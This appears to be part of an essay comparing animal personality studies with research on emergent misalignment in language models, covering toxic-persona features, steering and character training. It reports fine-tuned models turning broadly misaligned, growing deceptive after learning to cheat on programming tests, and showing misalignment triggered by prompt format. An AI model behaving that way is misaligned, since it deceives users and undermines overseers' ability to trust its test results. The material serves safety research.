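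Training examples can also differ in ways that researchers did not intend. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, risky advice could misalign the model again. The zebrafish breeders faced a similar difficulty, since choosing fish that stay still may also favour weak swimmers.

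### The features behind the change

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large list:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one token, nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers make a persona vector from a trait they have already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features from ordinary text and researchers name them afterwards.

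1. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked 1,000 features whose activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
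4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly and named the features accordingly.

The strongest feature was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its increase during fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

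Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, so the model also shows more of those characters' other behaviour. In a breeder's terms, this would be a correlated response with a shared cause. Comparing the two trout lines could not establish such a cause.

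Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model read identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations were similar across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf used them to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

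Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which left it no narrow fault to generalise. This experiment therefore cannot show that the directions turn a narrow fault into broad misalignment. Adding them to an untouched model is better evidence that they can produce broad misalignment, though it does not show that they do so in ordinary fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues also found that a feature that can cause misalignment is not necessarily what causes it in a fine-tuned model. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than in any of their fine-tuned models. But the features that rose most during fine-tuning were not the most effective for steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that best induced misalignment did not reliably remove it from misaligned models. Similarly, experiments with cortisol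 implants did not settle why HR trout usually lose fights.

Vetter and colleagues also ran the control that the study of 53 traits lacked. In three of the models, they steered with 50 randomly chosen features that had also shifted during fine-tuning. These features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their meaning. Disturbing a model therefore does not usually make it malicious, though only a fifth of the features chosen by meaning did so.

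### Which behaviours change together

A single misalignment rate can hide several separate changes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination. They left out test questions from the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room the behaviour had to get worse:

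Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, but if discrimination rises by the same 20 points from zero, Δ is 0.2. Deception increased in every model and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets, but it started at 46% to 70%, so the formula magnifies the increase.

Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Wang and colleagues similarly found that adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did increase errors. "Misaligned", like "bold", seems to cover several traits that can change separately.

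Some of the changes may reflect lost ability rather than a change in character. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average Δ, at 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. A less able model may give more wrong answers without being more inclined to mislead. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B had an average Δ of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached only part of this model's unusual structure. If so, the null result reflects a weak treatment rather than a resistant model.

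### Training a chosen character

Developers also train characters on purpose. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions while following the statements, and the smaller model was trained to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these as well.

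To test whether the characters persisted, they gave each model 500 questions with eight different instructions to drop any act, such as to ignore role-play and respond in a way true to its real identity. A separate program then tried to identify which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Models given a character only by a prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Steering worked well under these instructions in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained characters were the most recognisable on average.

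In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more". On a scale from 0 to 1, the program's accuracy was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the training on reflections and conversations, it was 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

These results show that a trained manner of speaking persists when a prompt or an earlier answer pushes the model toward a different one. They show less about values, since the program can recognise a poetic or sarcastic answer from its style alone, and a model trained to be loving could still pass if it kept its gentle tone but gave harmful advice.

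Maiya and colleagues also measured how training changed each model's overall preferences. They told a model to adopt one of two traits and let it choose, then had GLM 4.5 Air judge which one it had chosen. Across 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they found that training had strengthened the intended traits and weakened opposing ones. GLM 4.5 Air had also taught the models their characters, so it may have been detecting its own version of each trait. The researchers acknowledge that using models as judges risks circularity.

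They report little effect on general ability, but in Qwen some unplanned changes were large. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by 8 to 11 percentage points with all three characters. The shared training procedure probably caused this, because accuracy rose with both a loving character and a malicious one. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by about 7 points with the two benevolent characters, although one of them was supposed to tell hard truths. Training another copy in the same way on a neutral character would show which changes come from the procedure.

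### What counts as an individual

It is obvious what counts as an individual fish, but for a language model the individual could be a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a character that a prompt assigns, or a single conversation.

Copies of the same weights count as one individual. Given the same prompt, they differ only in their random choices among likely words. The variance between copies, V_I, is therefore zero, and so is repeatability, even if the model gives almost the same answer every time. Testing whether a model has a personality in the sense used for animals requires comparing different sets of weights.

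Suppose half the models in a population give a misaligned answer to a question 10% of the time, and the other half 30%. V_I is then 0.01, and V_R is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. A single answer has a repeatability of 0.01 / 0.16, or about 0.06, which is lower than the estimates for guppy cortisol. With 100 answers per model, lasting differences account for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0015), or 87%, of the variance in the averages. Researchers can start every conversation with exactly the same model, so it doesn't get used to the question the way guppies got used to the beaker after one or two confinements.

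Collecting more answers from the same few models cannot make up for training too few, because models trained on the same data can behave differently. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds resemble two lines of fish bred under the same rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that hinted at the identity of Adolf Hitler, with an added instruction meant to keep the models from adopting that identity. Under one later prompt, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

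Although changing a seed is much easier than founding another trout line, Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset, because of cost, and Vetter and colleagues used one throughout. Their results therefore have part of the same weakness as the Windermere trout results, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern across that range of models and datasets.

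Some of the evidence fits better if the character is treated as the counterpart of an individual fish. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes the persona selection model, a theory in which later training brings out and refines one character whose traits largely explain how the model behaves. The theory does not predict how coherent that character will be, so one set of weights might hold both a helpful character and a malicious one that appears only after certain prompts. A single conversation is more like one day's test of a fish, because a model's position on the Assistant Axis changes with the latest message.

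### Inheritance, stressors and surroundings

Heritability has no exact counterpart in language models, because a fine-tuned model has one parent and starts with all of its weights. But researchers could still look for resemblances within model families. In Domingues's results, the two Gemma 3 models differed by 0.003 in average Δ and the two Qwen3 models by 0.039, while all pairs of the eight models differed by 0.186 on average. Two pairs are a very small sample. The resemblance also may not be inherited, because models from one developer share training methods, much as sibling guppies share a tank.

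Character training seems to override such starting differences. The three models' rankings of the roughly 150 traits correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving character. Maiya and colleagues also mention earlier work where traits passed from one model to another through text that seemed unrelated to those traits, when both models came from the same original model. This is closer to biological inheritance, because transmission depended on shared ancestry.

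A fixed set of questions can serve as the standard stressor for language models. Researchers can give every model the same words and record every activation as well as the answer, whereas no two trout experience confinement identically. But the questions may have appeared in a model's original training text. Outside researchers also cannot repeat Wang's measurements on GPT-4o itself, because they do not have its weights.

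The closest parallel to the transported trout comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When it was told to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code in its training, 25.0% were. Prompt wording also affected the control trained on code whose flaws users had openly requested. In GPT-4.1, prompts that mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose raised misaligned answers from near zero to 7.1%, although the rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

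As in the trout, a change of surroundings altered the behaviour while the inherited material stayed the same. The trout's difference in cortisol also lasted through the journey, but Dubiński and colleagues compared only the models' answers, not their activations, so they did not test for a similarly lasting internal difference. Measuring the toxic-persona feature with and without the coding instruction would test for one. If the feature stayed high in both cases, it would resemble the trout's cortisol difference. If it rose only with the instruction, it would be more like hunger, a temporary state that changes behaviour.

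### Which tests of mechanistic grounding the evidence passes

Character training fails these tests for now, because Maiya and colleagues measured behaviour and did not identify an internal state that produces it. The evidence on emergent misalignment does better:

| Condition | Evidence from language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can measure the state separately from the behaviour, and ranks last | Autoencoders learn from ordinary text, but few studies retest many independently trained models | Partly met |
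| The state predicts behaviour in a new situation | The toxic persona rises before standard tests show misalignment | Partly met |
| Changes within the natural range matter, and removing the difference reduces the behaviour | Subtracting features often restores good answers, but additions can exceed natural levels | Partly met |
| The change covers what the trait name covers and little else | Different features control different kinds of misbehaviour | Not met |
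| The evidence favours the name over a rival | Controls count against random disturbance, but not against sarcasm or fiction | Partly met |
| The claim still adds something in neutral terms | The feature can reveal changes that standard questions miss | Met |

The separation between state and behaviour is cleaner than for persona vectors but not complete, because Wang and colleagues still used misaligned answers to choose their ten features. When they ranked features by activation on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, so a researcher who did not know what to look for might have found them.

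The best evidence that the toxic persona feature predicts misalignment comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misalignment scores were still zero. Scores rose only once bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the main questions, but the feature had become more active, and the model was more deceptive in other tests. Steering with the feature did not reproduce all of this behavior, since it did not make the model claim to have used tools it lacked.

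Wang and colleagues noticed these patterns after finding the feature, so a forecast for new models would be stronger evidence. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before narrow training could predict alignment scores after it. However, Rao and colleagues found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends tracking internal and behavioural measures together throughout fine-tuning, alongside models trained on harmless data.

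The evidence from removing the state is stronger in language models than in trout, because nobody has yet done the equivalent in HR and LR fish. Wang and colleagues subtracted the toxic persona from misaligned models, and Vetter and colleagues cut the share of misaligned answers from one Gemma 2 model to about 1% in all three subjects by subtracting a single feature. The evidence for the other half of the condition is weaker, because both teams chose the steering strength by how many answers stayed coherent, not by how far the feature rises in ordinary fine-tuning.

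The names given to these traits are less well supported than the experimental results. Six of Wang's ten features relate to sarcasm or mockery, and others are most active on fiction. Vetter's steered Gemma 3 model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. A model that writes like a villain in a story and one that would act harmfully could give the same answers when asked what they would do with unlimited power. Giving both a task with real tools and an opportunity to cause harm would help distinguish them.
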